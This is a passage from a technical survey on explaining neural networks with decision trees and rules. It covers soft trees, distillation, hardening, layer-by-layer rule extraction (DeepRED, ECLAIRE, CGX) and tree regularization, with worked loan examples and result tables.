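| Leaf | Path probability | Probability of "lend" at the leaf | Product |
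|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 0.269 × 0.622 = 0.167 | 0.05 | 0.008 |
| Left, right | 0.269 × 0.378 = 0.102 | 0.40 | 0.041 |
| Right, left | 0.731 × 0.119 = 0.087 | 0.60 | 0.052 |
| Right, right | 0.731 × 0.881 = 0.644 | 0.95 | 0.612 |

The output is the sum of the last column, 0.713. At an income of 35,000 it would be 0.61.

### Growing a soft tree

Jordan and Jacobs fixed the shape of the tree before training, whereas İrsoy, Yıldız and Alpaydın grew the tree during training in their 2012 conference paper *Soft Decision Trees*. Their program replaces a leaf with a gate and two new leaves, trains only those three nodes, and keeps the split if the error on separate validation data falls. Random starting weights worked poorly, so the program starts each gate from the best ordinary single-feature split and uses gradient descent to tilt it.

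They compared soft and hard trees on ten regression tasks, where the output is a number, and ten two-class classification tasks. On regression, the soft trees had significantly lower error on six tasks, tied on four, and were always smaller. For California house prices, a soft tree with 3 nodes had a squared error of 0.312, while the hard tree needed 201 nodes to reach 0.326. In the abstract, they claim significantly higher accuracy in general, but on classification the soft trees did better on three tasks, worse on two and tied on five. On spam detection, the soft tree's accuracy was 78.4%, against 90.1% for the hard tree.

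A hard tree with oblique splits did almost as well as the soft tree on the three tasks the soft tree won. On the German credit data, for example, the soft tree scored 75.7%, the oblique tree 74.2% and the ordinary tree 69.1%. Most of the gain in classification therefore probably came from making the splits oblique, and little from making them soft.

Node counts also make soft trees look simpler than they are compared with hard trees. On the Boston house-price data, which has 13 inputs, the average soft tree had 11 nodes and the average hard tree had 18. But five of the soft tree's 11 nodes are gates with 13 weights and a bias each, or 70 numbers in total. The hard tree's eight or nine tests need only a feature and a threshold each, or 16 to 18 values in total.

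### Forests on top of a deep network

Kontschieder, Fiterau and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Neural Decision Forests*, attached the gates to a deep network. Each gate's total comes from one of the network's output units instead of directly from the input, and the trees replace the network's usual final layer. The loss for an input *x* with correct class *y* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the whole tree gives that class:

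*L* = −log Σ_ℓ π_ℓ(*y*) μ_ℓ(*x*)

where μ_ℓ(*x*) is the path probability of leaf ℓ and π_ℓ(*y*) is that leaf's probability for *y*. Training alternates between two jobs. With the gates fixed, finding the best leaf distributions is a convex problem, which has no false minima to get stuck in. With the leaves fixed, gradient descent adjusts the gates and the network beneath them.

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, putting ten trees of depth 5 on top of a small image network cut its error from 0.9% to 0.7%. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, Kontschieder and colleagues replaced each of three final layers of a modified GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, with ten trees. This cut the share of images whose correct class was not among the top five guesses from 10.02% to 7.84%.

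These forests improve a network but explain very little about it. Thirty trees of depth 15 have about 983,000 gates, each of which takes 500 activations from inside the network as input. Hehn, Kooij and Hamprecht (2019) objected in *End-to-End Learning of Decision Trees and Forests* that the approach loses a main attraction of decision trees, that each input passes through only a few nodes. In practice, the forests became somewhat more like ordinary trees during training. After 100 passes through the training data, many gates still had intermediate outputs, but after 1,000 passes the outputs were clustered near 0 and 1, so each image reached only a few leaves with any substantial probability.

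### Distilling a network into a soft tree

In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) sought to explain a network by training a tree to copy its outputs, rather than by trying to understand its individual hidden units. Each gate in the tree takes the raw input. Each leaf holds the same distribution over the classes whatever the input, so they called the model a "hierarchical mixture of bigots".

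The tree's prediction is the distribution at the most probable leaf, which is 0.95 for the applicant above. Averaging over all leaves was slightly more accurate, but the explanation would then have to include every filter (a gate's set of weights) in the tree. To keep the gates from being too soft, Frosst and Hinton multiply each total by a constant β before applying the sigmoid, as Fu did with hidden units. With β = 5, the root sends the applicant right with probability 0.993 instead of 0.731.

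Their loss compares each leaf separately with the target distribution *T* and weights the result by the leaf's path probability *P*_ℓ:

*L* = −Σ_ℓ *P*_ℓ(*x*) Σ_k *T*_k log *Q*_k^ℓ

where *Q*_k^ℓ is the leaf's probability for class *k*. If the applicant repaid, so that "lend" is the correct label, the loss is 0.67 with β = 1, and 0.50 of that comes from the leaf that gives "lend" a probability of 0.05. The loss that Kontschieder and colleagues use would be −log 0.713 = 0.34, because good leaves can make up for a bad one in the average. A tree that answers from a single leaf can't rely on that.

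Training also needs a penalty to keep both branches in use. A gate can drift until it sends nearly every input the same way. The sigmoid is almost flat there, so gradient descent has hardly any slope to follow and one side of the tree stays idle. Frosst and Hinton calculate the average share of inputs that gate *i* sends right, counting each input by its probability of reaching the gate, and penalise uneven shares:

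α_i = Σ_x *P*_i(*x*) *p*_i(*x*) / Σ_x *P*_i(*x*)
*C* = −λ Σ_i [0.5 log α_i + 0.5 log(1 − α_i)]

The bracket is 0.69 for an even split and 2.31 for a split of 99 to 1. An uneven split may be right low in the tree, where a node may only have to separate a common class from a rare one. Halving the penalty at each level improved accuracy, as did estimating α over more training batches at deeper nodes, which see few examples per batch.

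In distillation, the target *T* mixes the true label with the network's output. If the network gives the repaying applicant a probability of 0.8 for "lend" and that alone is the target, the loss is 0.64 at the 0.95 leaf and 0.59 at the 0.60 leaf, so training moves the applicant slightly towards the 0.60 leaf. With the plain label, the losses are 0.05 and 0.51, and training moves the applicant strongly towards the 0.95 leaf. *Rectified Decision Trees* (2019) gives a related reason why such soft labels help ordinary tree learners. With plain labels, the class shares at a node with ten examples can only be multiples of a tenth, so the impurity score is coarse where data is scarce.

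Frosst and Hinton used three data sets, including Connect4 and Letter. Connect4 contains positions from the board game, and the task is to predict the final result. Letter describes capital letters by simple numerical attributes. The figures are accuracy on test data.

| Data set | Tree depth | Network | Tree trained on labels | Tree trained with the network's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 | 99.21% | 94.45% | 96.76% |
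| Connect4 | 8 | not given | 78.63% | 80.60% |
| Letter | 9 | 95.9% (ensemble) | 78.0% | 81.0% |

Distillation improved the tree's accuracy in every case, by two to three percentage points. This closed about half of the gap between the tree and the network on MNIST, but only a sixth of it on Letter. On Connect4, trees that Norouzi and colleagues had earlier trained by gradient descent reached 76.50% at depth 8 and 77.45% at depth 20.

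The paper gives no fidelity figures, but the accuracies set limits on fidelity. On MNIST, the tree misclassifies 3.24% of digits and the network 0.79%. They can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, and they must disagree on at least the difference between their error rates, so fidelity is between about 96% and 97.5%. On Letter, it is between 77% and 85%, so the tree disagrees with the ensemble on at least one letter in seven. That makes it a poor explanation of the ensemble, even though it classifies better than a tree trained on labels.

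### What a reader sees

A gate on MNIST has one weight per pixel, so its weights can be viewed as an image. Frosst and Hinton show a tree of depth 4 this way. At one of the lowest gates, only 3 and 8 remain likely, and the weights respond to the two places where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. On Connect4, the root separates games with pieces along the edges from games with pieces in the centre, which Frosst and Hinton present as something they learned about the game from the tree.

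These are the most favorable cases. The more accurate MNIST tree has 255 gates, and its explanation for a single digit is a path through eight filters with 784 weights each. No experiment on extracted trees described so far tested whether people can follow such a path, and the preference for trees without oblique splits gives reason to doubt that they can. On Letter, each of the 511 gates is a weighted sum of 16 attributes, which can't be viewed as an image.

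Digit filters are readable because MNIST digits sit upright in the middle of a small frame, so a given pixel means roughly the same thing in every image. In photographs, a dog can appear anywhere, at any size and against any background, so a weight on one pixel has no stable meaning. For an ImageNet photograph of average size, 482 by 415 pixels, a gate on the raw colours would also have about 600,000 weights.

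Kontschieder and colleagues could handle photographs because a deep network had already turned the pixels into useful features. But the gates then take hidden activations as input, and the tree was meant to spare the reader from interpreting those. Adaptive neural trees have the same difficulty. According to *A Survey of Techniques All Classifiers Can Learn from Deep Networks* (2019), they grow to whatever depth they need and learn a new representation of the data at every node and edge. *NBDT* (2020) describes neural-backed trees, which sit on top of an image network and use groups of classes to try to give their nodes meaning.

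### Hardening

A soft decision tree over named features can be hardened in two ways. The first keeps the filters and follows only the most probable path. Frosst and Hinton found that this loses little accuracy, but it leaves a weighted sum at every node, so the tree is still hard to read. The second reduces each weighted sum to a single feature, which makes the tree readable but loses more accuracy.

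In the loan tree, the root's total is *I* − 2*D*, and the simplest rule would keep only debts, the feature with the largest weight in absolute value. But two applicants with debts of 15,000 and incomes of 40,000 and 20,000 have totals of 1 and −1, so they belong on opposite sides, and any test on debts alone puts them together. Dropping income from the sum also leaves the test "−2*D* is above zero", which no applicant can pass, so the right half of the tree would go unused until someone refitted the threshold. The choice of feature also depends on the units. If income were measured in hundreds of thousands, its weight would be 10 and the rule would keep income instead.

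*Proper decision trees* (2025) notes that axis-aligned trees can produce only box-shaped regions. They therefore need extra nodes to approximate a slanted boundary, and hardening a tree of fixed size does not add any nodes.

*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) measured the drop in performance on control tasks, where a program receives a reward for acting well. The table gives test rewards (higher is better). SYMPOL, the paper's own method, trains a hard, axis-aligned tree from the start.

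| Task | Network | Soft tree | Soft tree after hardening | SYMPOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 500 | 500 | 128 | 500 |
| Swinging up a jointed arm | −72 | −77 | −205 | −80 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 241 | −124 | −221 | −57 |

On the first two tasks, the soft tree performed about as well as the network, but hardening it made it much worse. The hardened tree was a different policy, so it could not serve as an explanation of the soft one. On the landing task, none of the trees performed nearly as well as the network.

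### Hard trees trained by gradient descent

SYMPOL builds on *GradTree* (2023), which uses the straight-through operator to train ordinary single-feature splits. Each node stores a score and a threshold for every feature. To classify an input, the node selects the highest-scoring feature, applies a sigmoid to the difference between the input's value and the threshold, and rounds the result to 0 or 1. The backward pass skips the selection and the rounding. Suppose a node splits on income at 30,000 and an applicant earns 29,000. With income in thousands, the sigmoid gives 0.27, which rounds to 0, so the applicant goes fully to one side. The sigmoid's slope at that point is not zero, so training can still move the threshold. For an applicant who earns 20,000, the slope is almost zero.

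The tree is hard throughout training, so it needs no hardening afterwards. However, training uses the gradient of a slightly different function from the one the tree computes, as *GradTree* acknowledges. *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (2026) criticises the straight-through approach because its updates can flow through every leaf and change every node, including nodes far from the input's path. It adds that DGT and ICCT, two earlier gradient-trained trees, use the straight-through operator at every internal node, so the approximations accumulate.

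Marton's doctoral thesis, *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), covers both GradTree and SYMPOL. Marton argues that single-feature splits suit tables because table columns often relate to the outcome separately, and that tree-based models still struggle with images and text. GradTree and SYMPOL trees learn directly from data or rewards, so they support Rudin's advice to skip the opaque model, but someone could instead train one on a network's outputs.

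### Soft trees as local explainers

Some recent work uses soft trees to explain one decision at a time. LIME, a popular method, makes many slightly altered copies of an input, labels them with the opaque model, and fits a simple model to the results, giving closer copies more weight. The simple model is usually a weighted sum. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) instead fit an ordinary tree, rewrite it as a small network with one unit per split and one per leaf, replace the hard thresholds with smooth curves, and train the network further.

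The extra training is essential. On a two-feature version of a wine data set, the softened tree's decision regions were badly distorted before training and sensible afterwards. Careless conversion therefore does damage in this direction too.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos explained a network with four hidden layers on eight tabular datasets. They measured fidelity with *R*², the share of the variation in the network's output near the input that the simple model reproduces. It is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a model no better than a constant.

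| Data set | Weighted sum | Ordinary tree | Soft tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 |
| Iris | 0.554 | 0.777 | 0.860 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Forest cover | 0.362 | 0.556 | 0.632 |
| California housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Ames housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

The soft tree beat the ordinary tree on all eight data sets and lost to the weighted sum only on Ames housing, but on three data sets it missed more than a third of the local variation. Its explanations also changed more when the researchers repeated the procedure with new random copies. On the digits, the average similarity between repeated explanations was 0.816, compared with 0.980 for the weighted sum. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that such variation can raise the chance of finding a more faithful explanation,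 but a refused applicant would probably object to getting different reasons on two days.

They say a user could get rules by tracing a path through the tree. In their analysis, though, the explanation is the slope of the soft tree's output with respect to each feature, a list of weights much like LIME's. The tree makes these weights more accurate, but the reader may never see any of its branches.

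## Layer-by-layer extraction from deep networks

Most extraction methods from the 1990s were developed on small networks with one hidden layer, and many needed hidden units that were either on or off. In 2001 Sato and Tsukimoto addressed the on-off requirement with CRED, an algorithm that uses a tree learner to choose the thresholds that matter in each hidden unit. In 2016 *DeepRED*, by Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, extended CRED to networks with any number of hidden layers.

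### CRED and DeepRED

CRED runs the training examples through the network and records the output of every hidden unit. C4.5 then learns a tree that predicts the network's class from these outputs. One branch of the tree might be "if unit 2 is above 0.5 and unit 1 is at most 0.6, lend". For each of the two tests, C4.5 learns another tree that predicts from the input features whether the test holds.

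Suppose unit 2 is above 0.5 for applicants who earn more than 30,000, for lower earners who own their home, and for lower earners who live with their parents. Suppose also that unit 1 is at most 0.6 for applicants with debts under 10,000 and for those with higher debts and a steady job. Substituting these descriptions into the branch gives six rules, because each of the three ways to pass the first test can combine with either of the two ways to pass the second. One of them is "if income is above 30,000 and debts are under 10,000, lend".

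DeepRED repeats the second step for every extra layer. It takes one class at a time, describes the output using tests on the last hidden layer, describes each of those tests using tests on the previous layer, and continues until it reaches the inputs. Then it combines these descriptions into rules on input features. Along the way it deletes redundant conditions and rules that no input can satisfy, such as one that requires an income both below 10,000 and above 20,000.

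Merging can produce an enormous number of rules. A test that an input can pass in five ways needs five rules, so a rule with four such tests becomes 5⁴ = 625 rules. If each replacement has three conditions, the 625 rules have up to twelve conditions each, and going back one more layer at the same rate turns each of them into up to 5¹², or about 244 million, rules. Many of these contain contradictions and can be deleted, but the program has to generate a lot of them first.

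Zilke and colleagues limited each run to 10 gigabytes of memory and 24 hours. Of 141 runs on five networks, 65 hit one of the limits, mostly the memory limit while the program merged rules for the first two layers. The hardest case was a network that separated handwritten 1s from other digits using 784 pixels. Only 4 of its 21 runs finished, all after the researchers had removed pixels the network could do without.

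DeepRED's strongest result was on a parity problem with eight binary inputs, in which the answer depends on whether an odd number of them are 1. Greedy tree learners fail on this problem because knowing any one input leaves the answer at fifty-fifty, so no first split looks better than another. Zilke and colleagues gave DeepRED and C4.5, a greedy tree learner, 150 of the 256 possible input combinations and tested them on the other 106. C4.5, trained on the network's outputs, never did better than chance. DeepRED's best rules matched the network on every combination.

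Layer-by-layer extraction needs fewer examples because the network computes parity in stages, first for pairs of inputs and then for pairs of those results, and each stage is a small problem. With four inputs, the examples 0011, 1101, 1000 and 0110 are enough. They include all four possible values of the first two digits and of the last two, and all four combinations of the two pairs' parities. A tree learner that is given only inputs and outputs would need all 16 cases.

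However, Zilke and colleagues had set this network's weights by hand, and training need not produce such tidy stages. The perfect copy was also hard to read. Changing any one input flips the answer, so every rule must include all eight inputs, and the full set has 128 rules with 1,024 conditions. On two artificial problems with trained networks, DeepRED beat C4.5 when the right answer depended on comparing features with one another, but C4.5 was more faithful and needed fewer conditions when a tree could easily represent the answer.

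### Replacing whole premises

*REM* (Shams, Dimanov and colleagues, 2021) adapts DeepRED for breast-cancer research. It can combine the extracted rules with rules from ordinary tree models, and clinicians can check the result against what they know. Its extraction component, REM-D, replaces C4.5 with the more efficient C5.0 and saves memory by substituting each set of rules as soon as it extracts them. Like DeepRED, it replaces conditions one at a time, so its running time still grows exponentially.

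*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) presents ECLAIRE, an algorithm that avoids the multiplication.

1. Run the training examples through the network and label each with the network's output.
2. For each hidden layer, train C5.0 to predict this label from the layer's activations, and write the tree as rules.
3. Take one of these rules, for instance "if unit 4 is above 0.2 and unit 7 is at most 0.9, lend", and mark each training example according to whether it meets the whole premise.
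4. Train C5.0 to predict this yes/no mark from the input features.
5. Keep the branches that end in "yes" and give them the original rule's conclusion, "lend".
6. Repeat for every rule and every layer, and pool the results. A new input gets the class that most of its matching rules give, or a default class if none match.

ECLAIRE applies step 4 only once to the four-condition rule that became 625 rules in DeepRED. If the resulting tree has five "yes" branches, it produces five rules. Another rule whose tree has seven such branches brings the total to 12. Extra hidden layers add rules rather than multiply their number, because ECLAIRE connects each layer directly to the inputs and the output. With C5.0, ECLAIRE's running time grows at most in proportion to *dN*³*m*, where *d* is the number of hidden layers, *N* the number of examples and *m* the largest number of units or features in a layer.

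The change also makes the number of rules more predictable. Shams's group had attributed REM-D's erratic rule counts to the networks' random starting weights, but Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute them to the multiplication. If small changes in the data make a tree produce eight rules instead of four, REM-D turns a premise with four such conditions into 4,096 rules instead of 256, whereas ECLAIRE would have eight instead of four. In their first experiment, REM-D averaged 3,337 rules (standard deviation 6,281) and ECLAIRE averaged 87 (standard deviation 16).

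The tradeoff is that ECLAIRE's rules do not describe how one layer leads to the next. The hidden layers only supply intermediate yes/no questions for C5.0 to answer from the inputs. Because of the vote in step 6, explaining one decision also requires finding all the rules that match the applicant, not just one path.

### What the hidden layers added

The important comparison is with PedC5.0, which trains C5.0 on the same inputs and network outputs but ignores the hidden layers. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested both methods on six tasks, using fully connected networks with two to five hidden layers. XOR is an artificial task with 1,000 points and ten random features, only the first two of which affect the class. In the two METABRIC tasks (MB-ER and MB-HIST), the goal is to predict a breast tumour's subtype from about 1,000 gene-expression measurements per patient. MAGIC and MiniBooNE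 come from particle physics, and Letters describes capital letters by 16 attributes. The table gives test fidelity from fivefold cross-validation, with the number of rules in brackets.

| Task | PedC5.0 | REM-D | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 53.0% (1) | 88.2% (3,337) | 91.4% (87) |
| MB-ER | 93.0% (22) | 92.3% (1,573) | 94.7% (48) |
| MB-HIST | 89.3% (13) | 89.4% (71) | 89.4% (30) |
| MAGIC | 85.4% (58) | 81.1% (3,617) | 87.4% (396) |
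| MiniBooNE | 94.1% (151) | 87.3% (1,183) | 94.6% (1,485) |
| Letters | 60.3% (468) | 4.0% (13,144) | 55.7% (1,219) |

ECLAIRE was at least as faithful as REM-D on every task. On the larger tasks, REM-D often exceeded the six-hour limit unless the researchers pruned its trees so heavily that they lost much of their fidelity.

Layer-by-layer extraction shows a large gain over PedC5.0 only on XOR, where a point is positive if exactly one of the first two features is above 0.5. Splitting on either feature alone leaves both halves evenly mixed, so C5.0 found no useful test and predicted the same class for every point. A hidden layer can turn this into an easier problem, such as detecting whether the first feature is high and the second low. A quarter of the points meet that condition, which gives a Gini impurity of 0.375. Splitting on the first feature puts all of them in one half, where they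 make up half the points. This lowers the average impurity to 0.25, so a greedy learner can find the split.

Elsewhere the gains are small and require many more rules. ECLAIRE gained 1.7 points on MB-ER with about twice as many rules, and 2.0 on MAGIC with nearly seven times as many. On MiniBooNE it gained half a point with almost ten times as many rules. A test fold there has about 26,000 events, so roughly 1,330 extra rules produced about 130 extra matches. Extraction took 49 minutes, compared with a minute and a half for PedC5.0. Using half of the training data halved ECLAIRE's time and rule count but lost up to half a point, which is as large as its whole advantage on this task.

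Even those small gains may not come from the hidden layers. ECLAIRE combines the rules of many trees by voting, which the paper compares to the way a random forest reduces variance. A forest trained only on the network's outputs would have the same benefit, but none of the baselines is a forest. The researchers also chose each method's pruning settings by its performance on the test data, which makes differences of half a point hard to trust.

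The choice of tree learner had a large effect on the Letters task. ECLAIRE did worse than PedC5.0 there, probably because a premise that leads to one of 26 letters holds for few examples, and trees handle such imbalanced data badly. Replacing C5.0 with CART throughout raised fidelity by 25 points to 85.2% for the version that ignores the hidden layers, and raised ECLAIRE's to 85.3%. Using the hidden layers therefore added only 0.1 points, and ECLAIRE needed 3,706 rules, against 1,094 for the other version. Letting ECLAIRE also use the raw input features in step 2 raised its fidelity to 88.8%, with about 4,800 rules.

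In MB-HIST, 91.3% of patients have the same tumour type, and the network's accuracy is 91.2%, no better than always predicting that type. If the network predicts it about as often as it occurs, a rule set that always predicts it would have a fidelity of around 91%, higher than that of every method in the table. ECLAIRE's rules do contain some information about the rarer type. Their AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with one type gets a higher score for it than a randomly chosen patient with the other, is 77.4%, compared with 72.5% for PedC5.0 and 50% for guessing.

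The paper reports 97.9% accuracy for the MiniBooNE network, which can't be right. ECLAIRE's rules are 91.4% accurate and disagree with the network on 5.4% of events, so the network's accuracy can be at most 96.8%. The paper gives the same accuracy, with the same margin of 0.3, for the MB-ER network, so the MiniBooNE figure is probably a copying error. The fidelity results don't depend on this figure.

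### Shorter rule sets

*CGXplain* (Hemker, Shams and Jamnik, 2023) introduced CGX, which keeps much of ECLAIRE's design but replaces the greedy tree learner with column generation, an optimisation technique for choosing among more options than a computer could list. CGX starts with a few candidate rules, solves a linear program to find the best combination of them, and then searches for a missing rule that would improve the combination. It repeats the last two steps until it finds no such rule. The objective penalises every rule and every condition, so users can choose how much fidelity to trade for brevity.

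One version of CGX learns rules from the network's inputs and outputs alone. A second version corrects those rules using the hidden layers. For each layer, it learns which activations go with disagreements between the rules and the network, rewrites the result in terms of the inputs, and adds a new rule only if it raises fidelity. The table gives fidelity, with the number of rules in brackets. The FICO dataset contains applications for home-equity credit.

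| Task | ECLAIRE | CGX, outputs only | CGX with hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 91.4% (87) | 92.4% (3.6) | 92.4% (3.6) |
| MB-ER | 94.7% (48) | 93.7% (4.2) | 94.7% (5.9) |
| MB-HIST | 89.4% (30) | 89.1% (5.2) | 89.6% (6.8) |
| MAGIC | 87.4% (392) | 90.4% (5.0) | 91.5% (7.4) |
| FICO | 66.5% (161) | 91.1% (3.6) | 92.4% (5.1) |

The table probably swaps ECLAIRE's fidelity and accuracy on FICO, as it seems to do for C5.0. It lists an accuracy of 84.9% for ECLAIRE's rules, although the network is only a little over 70% accurate. Nearly all the other methods have fidelity above 84% and accuracy of 65% to 72%.

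Rule learners can reach high fidelity on XOR, the task where ECLAIRE had its best result, without using the network's hidden layers. CGX reached 92.4% with about four rules using only the network's inputs and outputs, and Bayesian Rule Sets, also trained on only these, reached 91.3% with nine. C5.0 missed the pattern because it picks one split at a time. On the other four tasks, using the hidden layers raised fidelity by 0.5 to 1.3 points and added only one to three rules. The gain was largest on FICO, where the network makes the most errors. Hemker and colleagues recommend the simpler version, without the hidden layers, for easy tasks.

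Lage's participants could use rule sets this short, though a doctor would also need to know what the selected genes do. CGX returns the same rules every time for a given network, whereas ECLAIRE's can change with the random seed. To check whether the rules rely on the same features as the network, Hemker and colleagues compared feature rankings from the rules with rankings from LIME and from SHAP, another method that estimates how much each feature affects a network's output. CGX's rankings agreed with LIME's and SHAP's more closely than ECLAIRE's did. This only partly tests for the postcode-and-income problem, because SHAP and LIME are themselves approximations.

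The network was often unnecessary for getting a small, accurate model. Hemker and colleagues ran column generation on the true labels, without the network. The resulting rules were 15.6 points less accurate than those of the full CGX on XOR, but within two points on the other tasks and slightly better on MB-HIST.

El Mekkaoui and colleagues reviewed 89 papers on rule extraction and found that most methods suit shallow networks. ECLAIRE can in principle handle any architecture, but the largest network in its experiments has about 130,000 weights and biases, and the deepest has five hidden layers.

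### Convolutional networks

Image classifiers usually contain convolutional layers, in which each unit takes input from a small patch of the image or of the previous layer, and units at different positions share the same weights. In *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020) tested how well m-of-n rules could describe each layer of such networks. They described each layer in terms of the one before it, using the network's real activations as inputs, so errors in one layer's rules could not affect the next layer's results.

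For each unit, the program picks the threshold that gives the most information about the network's output, and it picks thresholds for the incoming units in a similar way. It then sorts the incoming units by the size of their weights and tries every m-of-n rule on the first unit, the first two, the first three and so on. With 128 incoming units, it tries about 8,300 rules, while the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of units. It keeps the rule with the lowest sum of error and a complexity penalty, which depends on how long the rule would be as plain conjunctions. On small networks, these rules were within about three points of the accuracy of CORELS, a slower program that finds optimal rules.

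In one example from a classifier of clothing images, the most accurate rule for a first-layer unit required at least 5 of 13 conditions to hold. Shortening it to 3 of 4 conditions raised the error by about 70%, and a rule with a single condition had five times the original error.

The final layer was much easier to describe. On three image data sets, simple rules for the output units were right 98.7% to 99.9% of the time. Each of the ten output units in a digit classifier should respond to only about a tenth of the images, so a rule that always predicts no response would be right about 90% of the time. The best rules remove most of the remaining error. But Odense and d'Avila Garcez found no accurate rules of any length for the final layer of a network whose earlier layers had learned without labels. Their abstract nevertheless lists such networks among the successes.

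Rule extraction mostly worked poorly on the hidden layers. Even with some complexity allowed, rules for the second layer had errors of 6% or more in two of the networks. If a later rule depends on three units, and the rule for each is independently wrong 6% of the time, all three are right only 83% of the time. Errors were higher still for the third layer in the two networks trained in the usual way, perhaps because many of its incoming units matter slightly and no short rule can include them all. Odense and d'Avila Garcez concluded that rule extraction may be impossible as a general way to explain a network's internal logic, though they noted that a better search might find simpler rules.

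They also replaced the output layer of a digit classifier with m-of-n rules and tested it on 1,000 adversarial examples, images altered slightly to make the network fail. They suggest that the rules may be more robust, because the rules classified 376 of the images correctly and the network classified none. The rules and the network therefore disagreed on at least 376 images, so fidelity on these images was at most 62.4%, although the rules had matched the output units 99.6% of the time on ordinary digits.

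A final-layer rule can be as short as "this image is a 3 if at least two of these three units are on". But those units are in the third layer, where the search had the most trouble finding rules, so a reader learns which units matter but not what they respond to. Odense and d'Avila Garcez propose explaining those units with methods that highlight the relevant parts of an image.

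## Training networks that a small tree can approximate

Most of the methods described so far look for the tree or rules that best describe a finished network. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a small tree may not be able to copy the resulting network. *Beyond Sparsity* (Wu, Hughes and colleagues, 2017) changes the training instead. A deep network can often reach similar accuracy with many different settings of its weights, and some of those settings might be much easier to copy than others. To find them, the paper's method, tree regularization, adds a penalty to the training loss that grows with the size of the tree needed to copy the network.

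### The path-length penalty

The training procedure minimises

Σₙ loss(*y*ₙ, *ŷ*(*x*ₙ, *W*)) + λ Ω(*W*)

where *W* stands for all the network's weights, *ŷ* is its output for input *x*ₙ, *y*ₙ is the correct label, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ω(*W*) is an average path length. To calculate it, the program runs the training inputs through the network, rounds each output to yes or no, fits an ordinary single-feature tree to these answers, prunes the tree, and counts how many tests the average input passes through.

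Suppose the tree for a lending network first tests whether income is above 30,000. It refuses 50 of 100 applicants after this test, refuses 20 more after a second test on missed payments, and decides on the other 30 after a third test on debts. The average path length is (50 × 1 + 20 × 2 + 30 × 3) / 100 = 1.8. With λ = 10, the penalty is 18. A simpler network that uses only income has a path length of 1 and a penalty of 10. Training therefore favours the first network only if its loss, summed over the 100 applicants, is more than 8 below the simpler network's. With the usual logarithmic loss, raising the probability of the right answer from 0.5 to 0.9 for 14 applicants lowers the loss by about that much.

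Wu and colleagues penalised path length rather than node count because node count penalises trees that decide most cases quickly but need elaborate tests for a few outliers. Their penalty suits a doctor, who follows one path at a time, better than an auditor, who reads the whole tree, because it doesn't directly limit the number of branches.

### Predicting path length from the weights

Gradient descent can't use this penalty directly because a tiny change in one weight usually changes no answers, so the path length has no useful gradient. It can't directly train an ordinary tree for the same reason.

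Wu and colleagues therefore trained a second network to predict the path length from the weights of the first. It has one hidden layer of 25 units and takes every weight of the main network as an input. During training, the program fits trees to the main network, records the network's weights with the resulting path lengths, and trains the predictor to minimise the squared error on these pairs. The predictor is smooth, so its gradient estimates which weight changes would shorten the tree's paths.

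The predictor has little data to learn from. The sepsis network had up to 41,400 weights, and the predictor typically learned from about 100 settings of them. Wu and colleagues added random settings and settings from training runs without the penalty, and discarded old settings that no longer resembled the current network. A predictor with 100 hidden units overfitted, predicting path lengths very well for a short time and then quickly getting worse.

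### Sepsis, HIV and speech

Wu and colleagues compared their tree regularization with L1 and L2, two standard penalties on the absolute values and squares of the weights, respectively. On a toy problem, in which the class depends on whether a point is above a parabola, strong L1 and L2 penalties reduced the network's boundary to a simple line with poor accuracy. Tree regularization produced a boundary of horizontal and vertical pieces, which a tree can copy.

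The main experiments used gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that, like the LSTM, read a sequence step by step. The last column of the table compares the networks' AUC at equal path lengths.

| Task | Data | Fidelity of the tree | Gain over L1 and L2 penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial sequences | 100 sequences of 50 steps, 14 yes/no features | 88% | AUC near 0.9 at path length 10; the others needed over 25 |
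| Sepsis, five outcomes | 11,786 intensive-care patients, 35 measurements per hour | 81% to 93% | 0.05 to 0.1 at path lengths 2 to 10 |
| HIV, 15 outcomes | 53,236 patients, 40 measurements per period | 84% to 93% on five outcomes | 0.03 to 0.15 at path lengths 10 to 15, for a low immune-cell count |
| Speech: is this sound a stop, such as "b"? | 6,303 recordings | 85% | 0.05 to 0.1 at path lengths 20 to 30 |

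Wu and colleagues knew the rule that generated the labels for the artificial sequences, and the smallest tree they showed was consistent with it. A sepsis specialist found the tree for mechanical ventilation sensible because it used measures of breathing. The tree for death in hospital assigned a high risk to some young patients without organ failure and a low risk to some with organ failure. This odd result led to hypotheses about variables missing from the data.

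That tree had the lowest fidelity, 81%, so it disagreed with the network on about one case in five. The fidelity figures also have no baseline for comparison, which matters if the network rarely predicts death. The disagreement may arise partly because the trees appear to use only the current hour's measurements, while a GRU also keeps information from earlier hours.

The paper's appendix includes smaller networks trained without any penalty, which provide a more demanding comparison. The large networks have 100 hidden units for sepsis and 75 for speech. The sepsis path lengths are totals for five trees.

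| Model | Sepsis: AUC for ventilation | Sepsis: path length | Speech: AUC | Speech: path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large network, no penalty | 0.878 | 94.2 | 0.962 | 69.0 |
| Large network, moderate penalty | 0.881 | 61.0 | 0.929 | 46.7 |
| Large network, strong penalty | 0.834 | 48.2 | 0.900 | 28.4 |
| Large network, very strong penalty | 0.675 | 26.1 | 0.708 | 17.2 |
| Network with 5 hidden units, no penalty | 0.880 | 45.4 | 0.945 | 49.3 |
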